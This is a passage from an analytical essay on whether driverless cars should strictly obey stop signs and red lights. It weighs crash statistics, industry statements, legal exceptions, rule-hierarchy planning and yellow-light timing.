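The last three figures exclude crashes counted in the first two rows. They add up to more than the remaining 67% because one crash can involve several errors.

Cars that perceive better than people and are never incapacitated would therefore prevent 33% of the crashes. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) points out that even this assumes every vehicle is self-driving, the sensors work perfectly and the systems never malfunction. The institute says designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to avoid the other two-thirds.

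The "two-thirds" figure slightly overstates what such a design could do. A chart in IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) divides the remainder into 61% from poor driving decisions, 4% from unknown causes and 2% from vehicle failures such as burst tyres. The 61% also includes honest misjudgements. Speeding contributed to 23% of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15%. Rolling stops could make up only part of that 15%.

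The preventable share is probably larger than a third, because the sample leaves out the hours after midnight, when drunk driving is common, and predates the spread of smartphones. The study also included no driverless cars. It is good evidence that human drivers' choices, not only their lapses, cause a large share of serious crashes, so a car that copied those choices would give up much of the safety that automation offers. It doesn't show how much of that loss would come from rolling through a quiet stop sign.

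### The industry's reply

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities, objected to the IIHS study on the day it was announced. PAVE wrote in its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) that developers can program their cars "to never speed or break traffic laws", and that those behaviours caused 38% of crashes, according to the study. PAVE added the 34% of crashes that it said better perception and sobriety could prevent, for a total of 72%.

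The 38% figure is too high. It adds the speeding and illegal-manoeuvre figures, but some crashes may involve both. In Mueller's breakdown, the four most common planning factors total 44%, but only 41% of crashes had any planning factor, so some crashes must have been counted more than once. A speeding driver may also have misjudged a gap, and might have crashed even at the legal speed.

PAVE objected mainly to the study's premise, a car that isn't designed to respond safely to what it perceives, and this objection didn't depend on the arithmetic. PAVE compared the premise to observing that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round", according to Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*. The reporter in Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* similarly asked whether developers weren't already trying to avoid such errors.

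The two organisations largely agree that a driverless car should obey traffic law and put safety first. They differ over whether companies can be trusted to build it that way when passengers want to get there faster. According to Land Line, PAVE said that letting speed override safety made sense in science fiction, but that no developer had "even hinted that this would be an option".

This assurance has held up only in part. Four months later Tesla released its rolling-stop function, though in a driver assistance system, not a driverless car. Waymo then made its driverless cars more assertive. Ludwick told Bindley that the cars make common-sense decisions involving trade-offs, and declined to discuss particular cases of rule-breaking. The cars will now cross the double yellow line in his delivery-truck example.

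None of this shows that Waymo has put speed above safety, and the company still says its cars are designed to stop fully. But obeying the law is a policy that a company can change in its next software release. In its reply, PAVE treated it almost as a property of the machine, while IIHS rightly treated it as a choice that developers still had to make and would have to keep making.

Passengers' preferences are mixed, but Deng and He found that strict compliance with traffic rules and conservative speeds strengthened riders' trust in driverless taxis. A company that wants nervous customers to try its cars therefore has a commercial reason to make those cars stop at red lights.

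### Whether human drivers would follow the example

If a company's cars openly rolled through stop signs, other drivers might take it as permission to do the same. Those drivers lack the car's all-round view, but they might reason that its engineers had studied the risk and wouldn't let it roll through unless that was safe.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is suggestive. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, says that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth car went by before the assistant wrongly answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms,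 and the car behind it did the same.

That last driver may have followed the Waymo's example, or may have been impatient to pass all along. The Waymo's good example evidently had little effect on the four human drivers who had already gone past. One incident can't show which explanation is right, and there is little research that could.

Most of the available research is about how closely people follow automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* describes field tests with an automated Chevrolet Bolt from Texas A&M University, in which human drivers felt more comfortable behind the car and left shorter gaps. Trust in the technology may explain this better than the way the car drove. Whatever the reason, following a car closely is different from copying its violations.

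In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) found in laboratory experiments that driving assistance can change how people coordinate, and that automatic braking and automatic steering have different effects. They warn that tacit norms of give and take could break down when machines with no commitment to those norms are involved in people's decisions. This gives the erosion argument some support, but the participants were using the assistance in their own driving, whereas the worry about stop signs concerns what people learn from watching someone else's car.

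A car's influence may even weaken as people encounter it repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested an autonomous car that tried to make people yield or slow down. When the car used existing methods, online participants learned to ignore it over repeated encounters, and the 12 in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it. The online change was statistically significant on a highway and at an intersection, but not at a roundabout.

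Field data could also be misleading. If a city found more rolling stops after driverless taxis arrived, human drivers might have changed their habits, or the taxis might be making the extra rolling stops. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a driving simulator, examining whether people change how they follow other vehicles as automated trucks become common or just end up behind different vehicles.

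*A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) said that there were too few automated cars on the road to test whether people would grow careless around them. There are many more now, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that there is still no large-scale data tracking how people interact with them over time. The erosion argument is therefore plausible but almost untested, and shouldn't carry much weight. Obeying signals also has a simpler effect that doesn't depend on norms, because on a single-lane street a car that stops fully at the line makes everyone behind it stop too.

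### When the law and safety come apart

Legal driving can be dangerous. Mueller describes one crash from the survey in which a driver took a wet downhill bend at close to the 40 mph limit, on rear tyres with no tread. The car slid across the road into a utility pole, and the driver was seriously injured. Investigators blamed the tyres first but also listed travelling too fast for the conditions. IIHS therefore wants driverless cars to do more than obey the law, for example by driving more slowly than a human would around many pedestrians or in poor visibility.

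Critics of strict obedience point to cases where following the rule adds danger. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll may run into the back of it when it stops. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reported that the automated car was hit from behind in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode. Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 California collision reports dated up to March 2026 and classed 266 (27.4%) as rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated car.

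But these are shares of crashes, not crash rates. A car that seldom hits anything will have a high share of crashes in which something hits it, even if such crashes are rare. The figures also don't show how many of the drivers behind expected the car to roll through and how many were looking at their phones. Where sudden stops are the problem, a car can brake earlier and more gently and still stop at the line.

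The written rules sometimes give too little guidance. California Highway Patrol officers zigzag across a freeway with their lights on to hold traffic back and clear the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he used common sense, slowed down and stayed behind. A Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder. Better knowledge of the vehicle code might have kept the car off the shoulder, but it also needed to recognize that the officer was holding traffic back.

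A harder objection is that a full stop seems to achieve nothing on an empty road. Defenders of the rule can reply that detecting nobody never proves the road is empty. An empty junction and one with an undetected cyclist give the car's planner the same information, and a rule that always requires a stop doesn't depend on telling them apart.

That reply is good but incomplete, since a car that has stopped must also rely on its sensors when it sets off again. Stopping gives the car another second or so to detect someone emerging from behind a parked van, and makes it enter the junction more slowly. The gain over a 2 mph roll may be tiny, because the car covers less than a metre a second at that speed, but it is larger for faster rolls.

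Stopping at empty junctions also helps human drivers keep up the habit for busy ones. This matters less for software, because engineers can write a rule that applies only when the car is alone, and using it repeatedly won't make the car careless in traffic. This difference supports allowing driverless cars an exception.

Rolling through is easiest to defend at an all-way stop with long sight lines, where any other driver should also be slowing down. At a red light, a driver the car has failed to detect may be coming through on green at full speed. That risk remains at three in the morning, when waiting feels most pointless and may take a minute instead of the second needed at a stop sign.

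## Breaking a rule only in stated cases, or changing the rule for machines

Some people favor a position between letting driverless cars copy human habits freely and making them follow existing traffic rules to the letter. One group would let a car break a rule, but only for a reason written down beforehand. Another would have the car obey every rule, and would ask legislators to rewrite those that make little sense for a machine.

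### The truck and the double yellow line

Ludwick's example of a delivery truck is a useful test of breaking a rule only in stated cases. A car can pass the truck only by crossing a double yellow line. As he told Bindley, a driver shouldn't cross the line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic.

The conflict is less clear than that, since the truck is obstructing the road and the car behind it is merely stuck. But it isn't obvious when the car should stop waiting. An old column in WardsAuto asked how long a self-driving car should sit behind a stalled car on such a road before breaking the law. The wait may be two minutes if a delivery driver is coming back, or all afternoon if a car has stalled. At a stop sign, by contrast, obeying the rule delays the car by a second or two.

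Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, worked out principles for cases like this with collaborators at Ford. Under the scheme that D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) set out in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car owes every road user a duty of care, meaning reasonable care not to harm them, and it may not breach its duty to one person to get out of trouble with another. It may set aside the traffic code only if all of the following hold:

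- it has to do so to avoid or lessen an imminent collision
- no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision
- it predicts that obeying would do more harm
- the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else

Otherwise the car obeys every explicit rule. Where a rule requires judgement, with words such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so", the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

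Nobody is about to crash into the delivery truck, so the exception for collisions doesn't apply. Whether a Waymo may pass the truck then depends on the state's traffic code. Some codes forbid crossing into the opposing lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction. Under those codes, D'Amato and colleagues would let the car count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go round it when that is reasonably safe. If the code makes no such allowance, in their view the car has no clear legal defence for passing and has to wait, and a developer who thinks the rule is a bad one should take it up with regulators.

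The exception for collisions follows the legal defence of necessity, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's jury instructions, for example, require that there was a real and imminent danger, that the defendant didn't intentionally cause it, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm done. A California judge, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, wrote that citizens can't be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The defence doesn't cover a passenger who is late for a meeting. Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that it doesn't cover a company whose cars speed because everyone else does either, though he acknowledges that some people in the industry favour letting cars do so.

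D'Amato and colleagues also describe how a planner would apply the principles. It looks about ten seconds ahead and sacrifices goals in a fixed order, starting with ride comfort. If another road user comes too close, the planner restores the gap while keeping its distance from everyone else and staying within the traffic code. It may consider an illegal path only when it predicts a collision that it cannot lawfully avoid, and that path must end with the car either obeying the code again or safely stopped.

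Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car swerves across the line. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian, because swerving would endanger someone who had no part in the problem.

### How good a reason has to be

Britain's law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, consulted the public on harder cases in *Automated Vehicles* (2018). They asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement (the sidewalk), exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. The last question arises because a car that always yields to pedestrians might never get through. The commissions left all three questions open, which Cycling Scotland (2019) welcomed in its response.

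*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examined the published responses, from a total of 178, on speeding and mounting the kerb. Most respondents would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow this at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although Britain's Highway Code tells human drivers to avoid doing so. Only about a third would let a car mount the kerb to keep traffic moving. Support clearly fell as the reason became weaker, but the respondents chose to take part, so these proportions may not match public opinion.

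Some respondents would let a driverless car briefly exceed the speed limit, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives, and proposed a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. None wanted cars to go much faster than the limit, and nobody supported speeding just because a passenger asked for it. Opponents replied that a car that needs to speed to finish a manoeuvre should have abandoned it or never started it.

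People who work on automated driving seem more permissive. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They watched a video in which an automated car, carrying a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty. Several interviewees said the car should pass. Only one, the group's only legal specialist, said outright that it should stay behind.

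The interviewers asked what the people in the video would do next, so most opinions about what the car *should* do were unprompted. The sample was also small, at 18 people, and some of them expected the human in the car to take control and overtake, which isn't possible in a driverless taxi.

Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strict compliance gets in the way of goals such as comfort, efficiency or air quality, the car should do what is practical, as long as it remains fully safe. Obeying the law stays the default, with tightly limited exceptions.

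The second guideline allows much more than Gerdes and his collaborators do. A company confident in its sensors could argue that the guideline permits rolling through an empty all-way stop, because doing so saves time and gives a smoother ride. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid it, because the rule to stop is explicit and there is no collision to avoid. If comfort and efficiency count as reasons, breaking rules "only for a stated reason" may permit most of what people like Wittes want.

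The interviewees didn't treat all rules alike, though. One thought a car waiting behind the cyclist, with the opposite lane empty, would look "stupid" to human drivers, but described stopping at a red light with no hazard in sight as a sign of integrity. Another said that automated cars should follow the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it.

### How a rule hierarchy works

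Even with a list of principles, the software still has to choose between two particular paths. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on driverless cars at the developer nuTonomy. The result, which they call a "rulebook", is a rule hierarchy in the sense used here.

Each rule is a formula that gives every possible path a violation score. Zero means that the path complies fully, and a higher number means a worse violation. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the number of seconds spent above the limit is a better score than a flat 1 for any speeding. Censi and colleagues advise against the flat score because a car that had to speed for a moment would score 1 whether or not it slowed down again.

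The designers then rank the rules. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the rules form a single list, the software can compare paths on the top rule first and move down to the next rule only to break a tie.

Here is the delivery truck with invented scores. The highest-ranked rule comes first.

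| Rule | Wait behind the truck | Pass at once | Pass when the oncoming lane is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (risk score) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Don't stay blocked (1 if blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep off the double yellow line (seconds across it) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Save time (seconds lost) | 600 | 0 | 20 |

The software rules out passing at once on the first row, although it is the fastest option. The other two paths tie there, so the software compares them on the second row and rules out waiting without crossing the line. The car therefore waits for a gap and then crosses. Because the second row decides the choice, the software never compares the 6 seconds on the wrong side with the 600 seconds lost.

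If the designers swap the second and third rows, the car stays behind the truck, even if the delay is ten hours instead of ten minutes, because staying within the line now ranks above saving time. Censi and colleagues got a similar reversal when they planned routes past a stationary vehicle for a test car. The car stayed in its lane and squeezed past when lane-keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher. If the obstacle is a cyclist, squeezing past obeys the rule about the line but frightens the cyclist more than crossing it would.

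The zeros in the first row are rounded, because driving on the wrong side of the road always carries a little more risk than sitting still. If the software recorded that difference, even as one in a billion, waiting would always score better on that row. One of Suryana's interviewees said more generally that a car aiming for zero risk might not move at all. Somebody has to decide how small a risk counts as zero, and that number may matter as much as the order of the rules.

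### A red light with an ambulance behind

Suppose the car is first in the queue at a red light, and an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind it. The car can stay behind the line, creep over it and pull to one side, or drive across the junction while the cross traffic has a green light. The scores are again invented.

| Rule | Hold at the line | Creep over and pull aside | Drive across |
|---|---|---|---|
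| Avoid collisions (risk score) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Make way for emergency vehicles (seconds of delay caused) | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Obey the red light (metres past the line) | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Save time (seconds lost) | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The first row rules out driving across and the second rules out holding still, so the car creeps forward and lets the ambulance through. Reed and colleagues say human drivers can use their discretion to do much the same. Under D'Amato and colleagues' principles, the car could do this only if the traffic code allowed it, because an ambulance stuck in a queue isn't an imminent collision. California's exception for "other emergencies" might allow it.

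Without the ambulance, every path would score zero on the second row, so the car would choose by the red-light rule and wait at the line. It would also wait on an empty street at three in the morning, where all three paths might tie on collisions too, whether the wait was 30 seconds or 30 minutes.

A planner that adds up weighted penalties will run a red light if the delay is long enough. If running the light adds 1,000 points and each second of delay adds one, the car will wait 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes, and then go. In a strict hierarchy, no amount of delay can outweigh a higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues do let designers put two rules at the same rank and combine their scores with weights, but the designers must then decide how much delay justifies running the light. A car with a rule hierarchy will therefore run a red light to save time only if its designers ranked time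 above the signal or level with it.

The same rigidity can produce behaviour that few people would deliberately choose. If the cross street is empty, driving across also scores zero for collisions. The car would then cross the whole junction on red instead of creeping four metres, because sparing the ambulance three more seconds of delay outranks any amount of red-light running. The designers could fix this by treating small delays to the ambulance as zero, but they would then have to choose another threshold.

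A high-ranking exception is also only as reliable as the software that detects when it applies. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, arose when a wrong prediction triggered a higher-ranked rule. A car that mistook a siren on the next street for one behind it could cross a stop line unnecessarily.

### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues think only the top priority on the list, human safety, is beyond dispute. They say national or global regulation, following public debate, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than engineers. Manufacturers could then set the less important ones themselves.

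Reed and colleagues also want elected legislators to decide, but they doubt that any list of rules can cover enough situations. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores each course of action by what a society values, with safety first. The car would choose the action with the best score, and governments would revise the formula as they saw how cars behaved. They oppose letting passengers adjust the formula, since someone might choose to protect themselves by endangering a pedestrian.

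When Reed and colleagues wrote, no legislator had produced such a formula. It would also make red lights less dependable, because a driver approaching on green would be relying on a calculation rather than on a rule. Reed and colleagues partly concede this when they say that if people expect automated cars always to stop at red, a car that doesn't may be driving without reasonable consideration for others.

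D'Amato and colleagues think the law has already largely worked out when a driver may break a traffic rule. Traffic codes give some rules priority over others. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state laws, forbids stopping in an intersection except when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic. Court decisions settle further cases. A Texas court, for instance, has said that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a straying cyclist. But few traffic cases reach an appeal court, and a ruling in one state doesn't bind courts in another.

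There is not yet an agreed order of priority. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) states that no framing brings together the many proposed principles and models. Without one, companies set the order themselves, and the public sees it mainly when something goes wrong.

Agreeing that safety comes first wouldn't settle every case either. Some of Suryana's interviewees cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, because overtaking is risky, while others cited it as a reason to pass, because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind. Many gave several reasons without ranking them, which Suryana and colleagues take as a warning against fixed hierarchies. But it may only show that people can avoid ranking their reasons when they don't have to turn them into software.

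### Gaps in the list and exceptions that spread

In 2019 nuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", sorted into roughly a dozen priority groups. If there are twelve groups and safety always comes first, the other eleven can be ordered in almost 40 million ways. Most of those orders are unreasonable, but nobody can test all the remaining ones against every street.

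A hierarchy applies the rules it has even when a needed one is missing. A signal stuck on red would hold the car in the second table indefinitely unless someone had added a rule for broken signals. Adding a rule at the bottom of the list is safe in the sense that it only breaks ties between paths the old rules scored equally. But a rule for broken signals has to rank above the red-light rule to work, and there it can change decisions the designers had already checked.

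Another worry is that exceptions will be applied more widely than intended. Some respondents to the British consultation feared that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the de facto limit, as has roughly happened with human drivers. Software doesn't slip into bad habits this way, but it can misclassify a situation and apply an exception where it shouldn't. A car allowed to cross a double yellow line to pass a parked truck might mistake the last vehicle in a queue at a red light for a parked one, and drive up the wrong side of the road toward the junction.

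Companies can also widen an exception in a software update, but records offer some protection. Reed and colleagues point out that automated cars log their position, speed and braking, so every violation is identifiable even if no police officer sees it. A regulator could require a company to report each crossing of a double yellow line, along with the reason its software recorded, and then check a sample of the recordings to see whether there really was a truck. No one could do this for human drivers, so the case for stated exceptions is much stronger for automated cars than for people.

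### Changing the rule for machines

Alain Kornhauser, who directs Princeton's transportation programme, would rather change the law than have cars break it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*, he complains that driving laws come with a "wink". The sign says 55 mph, but everyone knows that drivers can do 9 over, so he asks why the limit isn't 64. The article describes a prototype from the parts maker Delphi that obeyed every traffic law from San Francisco to New York and drew rude gestures from other drivers.

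Kornhauser sees no reason to require a car with all-round cameras, radar and laser rangefinders to come to a complete stop at a stop sign. He argues that stop signs, unlike yield signs, are there to make sure people have the chance to look both ways, and such a car can detect within a twentieth of a second whether something is coming.

He is right that a driverless car doesn't need time to turn its head, but it still can't see through a parked van. Where its view is blocked, the car needs to move slowly enough to stop for anything that might come out, and at some corners that will mean almost stopping anyway. Other people can also tell from the stop what the car is going to do, and its sensors don't give them that information. So the argument, like others for rolling, works best at an empty all-way stop with open views and doesn't extend to red lights.

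A full stop has risks that Kornhauser doesn't mention. According to Reed and colleagues, Goodall found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, and thought that where and when they stopped at intersections had probably contributed. Legally allowing them to roll instead of stopping fully might prevent some of those collisions, but not the ones caused by inattention.

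Changing the law also has an advantage over quietly breaking it, because the change is public. A legislature could allow the roll only under conditions like the seven that Tesla built into its rolling-stop function, require companies to report crashes, and repeal the permission if the results were bad. D'Amato and colleagues add that law-abiding cars give policymakers better control, because changing the traffic code directly changes how the cars drive. If a state raised a limit from 55 to 64 mph, a driverless fleet would drive at 64, while some human drivers would presumably start driving at 73.

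Reed and colleagues think that special traffic rules for automated cars are the wrong approach, because nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance. This is a good objection to a complete code for emergencies, but a weak one to a single narrow rule letting automated cars treat certain stop signs as yield signs. A more practical problem is that driverless cars and human drivers would then follow different rules at the same junction. A human driver at an all-way stop would have to recognise the driverless car and remember that it might not stop.

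Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, explored an extreme version of the idea. In their simulation, shown by IEEE Spectrum, every car drives itself and communicates wirelessly with the others. The cars cross a junction of multilane highways without signals or stop signs by passing through gaps in one another's traffic, so nobody relies on a red light.

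The scheme depends on every vehicle taking part. Kornhauser says a single person driving a 1954 Chevrolet would break it. Pedestrians and cyclists would break it too, unless they had a bridge or a signal of their own. It might suit a closed site such as a port, but it offers little guidance for a city street where most of the traffic is human.

### Two rules that legislators have already relaxed

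American law has loosened stopping rules before. Since 1982, Idaho has let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign, a rule now known as the Idaho stop. They must slow down and give way to anyone with priority, but they don't have to stop if the way is clear. They may also cross on a red light after stopping and yielding.

The Idaho stop looks like Kornhauser's proposal applied to bicycles, and part of the reasoning carries over to cars. A cyclist approaches slowly, with no bonnet or roof pillars in the way, so a full stop adds little to what they can see. A driverless car may have an even better view. But a cyclist who misjudges the gap is usually the one who gets hurt, whereas a two-tonne car mostly endangers other people. Stopping also takes physical effort for a cyclist but only briefly delays a car's passengers. The law shows that a state can legalise rolling stops and keep the duty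 to give way, but a legislature couldn't infer from cyclists' safety that cars would be safe doing the same.

Right turn on red is a closer comparison because it applies to cars. Most American states adopted it in the 1970s, largely to save fuel. It shortened drivers' waits but sent turning cars across crosswalks where pedestrians may have a walk signal. Many drivers ignore the law's main safeguard, the full stop before the turn.

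A driverless car could follow the permission to turn right on red as written. It could also avoid the typical human mistake of looking left for a gap in the traffic while a pedestrian steps off the kerb on the right, so it is reasonable to allow the turn. This is a weaker argument for letting the car skip the stop, because the pedestrian can't know what the sensors have detected, and a stationary car is the clearest evidence that it's safe to cross.

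## How much danger rolling through a signal adds

Whether a driverless car should roll through a red light or stop sign depends largely on how much danger that adds, which hardly anyone has measured directly. Researchers have good counts of people killed by red-light runners and fair counts of how often drivers roll through stop signs, but neither count shows the risk of a single careful roll.

### What American drivers do

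Crashes involving red-light running killed 1,119 people in the United States in 2024, up from 711 in 2014, and injured more than 141,000. Verra Mobility, a company that sells traffic cameras, reports these IIHS figures in *National Stop on Red Week 2026* (2026). *Red light running*, Hu's summary of the research for the institute, counts 1,086 deaths in 2023, half of them pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. NHTSA's *Children* (2026) puts all American traffic deaths in 2024 at 39,254, so red-light running was involved in about 3% of them.

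These deaths come mainly from drivers who entered the intersection just after the light turned red or crossed when it had already been red for some time. Hu notes that the term can also include turning right on red without a full stop. The count doesn't include stop signs.

*2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,699 drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity tied to the American motoring club. In the survey, 28% said that in the previous 30 days they had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, and more than half of those had done it only once. Yet 78% of drivers called this very or extremely dangerous. Drivers who rated their own skill highly were more likely to admit to it.

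In the Federal Highway Administration's *Leveraging the Second Strategic Highway Research Program Naturalistic Driving Study* (2017), drivers who said they never or rarely rolled through stop signs did so as often as those who admitted it. The study used recordings from volunteers' own cars at four rural junctions. Drivers stopped completely in 49.7% of 396 crossings. They slowed to below 3 mph in 65.9% and below 6 mph in 82.3%.

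Other counts vary widely. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions, where about 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled and 5.5% didn't stop at all. In Colorado, 44.5% of vehicles failed to stop properly at stop signs, according to Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* (2026). The cycling group and its partner, a company that sells enforcement cameras, chose sites where the community had flagged safety concerns, according to the group's *Driver Behavior Study*. The same project found a red-light violation rate of only 1.7%. Part of that gap is probably because many drivers reach a signal on green, but people do seem to treat the two rules very differently.

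### How often a violation is harmless

None of these figures shows how often a violation is harmless. Crash records leave out violations that didn't cause a crash, and roadside counts cover too few vehicles to include many crashes.

A rough estimate of the risk from late entries requires some guesswork. If the country has 230 million active drivers, and "a few times" in the AAA survey means three, "fairly often" ten and "regularly" twenty, drivers would enter on a fresh red about two billion times a year. With 1,119 deaths, that would be one death per 1.8 million violations, so nearly every violation would be harmless. But even if each violation saved a full minute, the total time saved would be less than the years of life lost. Assuming as before that each victim loses 40 years, the two would be equal at one death per 21 million violations.

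This estimate could be badly wrong in either direction. Many of the deaths involve drivers who crossed long after the light changed, while the survey asked only about late entries. People also under-report their violations. If they admitted to only a tenth of them, the time saved would nearly equal the life lost.

Drivers who commit violations differ from those who don't, which makes it harder to isolate the risk of the violation itself. Hu says red-light runners in fatal crashes involving several vehicles were more likely than the other drivers to be speeding or impaired. At rural stop signs, InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022) found that drivers who had been speeding, or who had repeatedly looked away from the road, were more likely not to stop. Failing to stop was also more common in the study's 38 crashes, near-crashes and similar events.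 But a driverless car that monitors the road and rolls through at walking pace has little in common with a distracted driver who never slowed down. The study also grouped rolling stops with full stops in much of its analysis, so it can't show how much risk rolling adds.

Human drivers also tend to roll through when the intersection is quieter. At all-way stops in the same study, drivers were 7.6 times as likely to make a full or rolling stop when another driver was on a different approach. A car that rolled through regardless of traffic would therefore be less safe than the human record suggests.

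### What happened when cameras made drivers stop

Red-light cameras provide better evidence, because they change how people drive without changing who is driving. Hu cites an IIHS study of large American cities, which found that cameras cut the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes by 21% and the rate of all fatal crashes at signalled junctions by 14%. In 14 cities that switched their cameras off, the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes was 30% higher than researchers would have expected with the cameras on.

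More stopping at red lights also leads to more rear-end crashes. A study sponsored by the Federal Highway Administration found 25% fewer right-angle crashes but 15% more rear-end crashes after seven cities installed red light cameras. Rear-end crashes tend to be much less severe, so there was still a net saving of more than $18.5 million. The complaint that a law-abiding car is more likely to be hit from behind is therefore fair, but at traffic lights the extra rear-end crashes cost less than the side crashes that stopping prevents. According to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*, automatic emergency braking will shrink the increase as more cars have it.

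The camera results cover red-light running, both just after the light turns red and later, and they don't apply to stop signs. The danger grows quickly the longer the light has been red. In Arlington, Virginia, cameras reduced violations most among drivers who entered well after the light changed. Many camera programmes don't ticket drivers who enter within the first half-second of red.

### The yellow light

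A driver who enters just after the change may have had no comfortable way to avoid it. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

where v is its speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the rate of braking. The first part is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The National Academies give 1 second and 10 feet per second squared as typical values for timing signals. At 45 mph, or 66 feet per second, the car needs 66 + 218 = 284 feet.

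Suppose the light stays yellow for 3.5 seconds. The car covers 231 feet in that time. A driver who is 250 feet from the line when the yellow appears can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the light turns red. Traffic engineers call the stretch between 231 and 284 feet from the line the dilemma zone.

A well-timed signal has no such zone. SSTI's *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* (2020) explains that states have generally timed their yellows with a 1960 formula meant to eliminate it. The formula gives 4.3 seconds for a car going straight at 45 mph. Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Yellow Change Interval for Through Movement* lists about 5 seconds for a 45 mph limit on level ground, because it allows for drivers who exceed the limit. A 3.5-second yellow is therefore short for this road, although it falls within the 3 to 6 seconds that the national manual allows, according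 to Kittelson's *How Long Should a Yellow Light Be*. Hu reports that adding about a second of yellow in Philadelphia cut red-light violations by 36%, so short yellows may be partly responsible for many late entries. The FHWA warns that if a yellow is too long, drivers start treating it as more green.

Now suppose a driverless car needs only 0.3 seconds to recognise the yellow and begin braking.

| At 45 mph with a 3.5-second yellow | Reaction of 1 second | Reaction of 0.3 seconds |
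|---|---|---|
| Comfortable stopping distance | 284 feet | 238 feet |
| Distance covered during the yellow | 231 feet | 231 feet |
| Length of the dilemma zone | 53 feet | 7 feet |
| Braking needed to stop from 231 feet | 13.2 ft/s² | 10.3 ft/s² |

The gap shrinks to a stretch of road that takes about a tenth of a second to drive, and the car can deal with it by braking very slightly harder than usual. Even the human driver could stop from anywhere in the zone by braking firmly, though much less hard than in an emergency stop, if the driver behind was paying attention.

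A driverless car can also prepare for the light to change. In a Virginia study, drivers who saw a signal countdown inside the car lowered their average speed by 15% and slowed three times as hard during yellow and red phases, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Found In-Vehicle Signal Countdown Timer Reduced Mean Speed by 15 Percent* (2025). A company could record how long the yellow lasts at every signal on its routes and have its cars slow down as they approach signals with short yellows. At 40 mph, the car with the 0.3-second reaction needs 190 feet to stop and covers 205 feet during the same yellow, so it can always either stop or reach the intersection before the light turns red.

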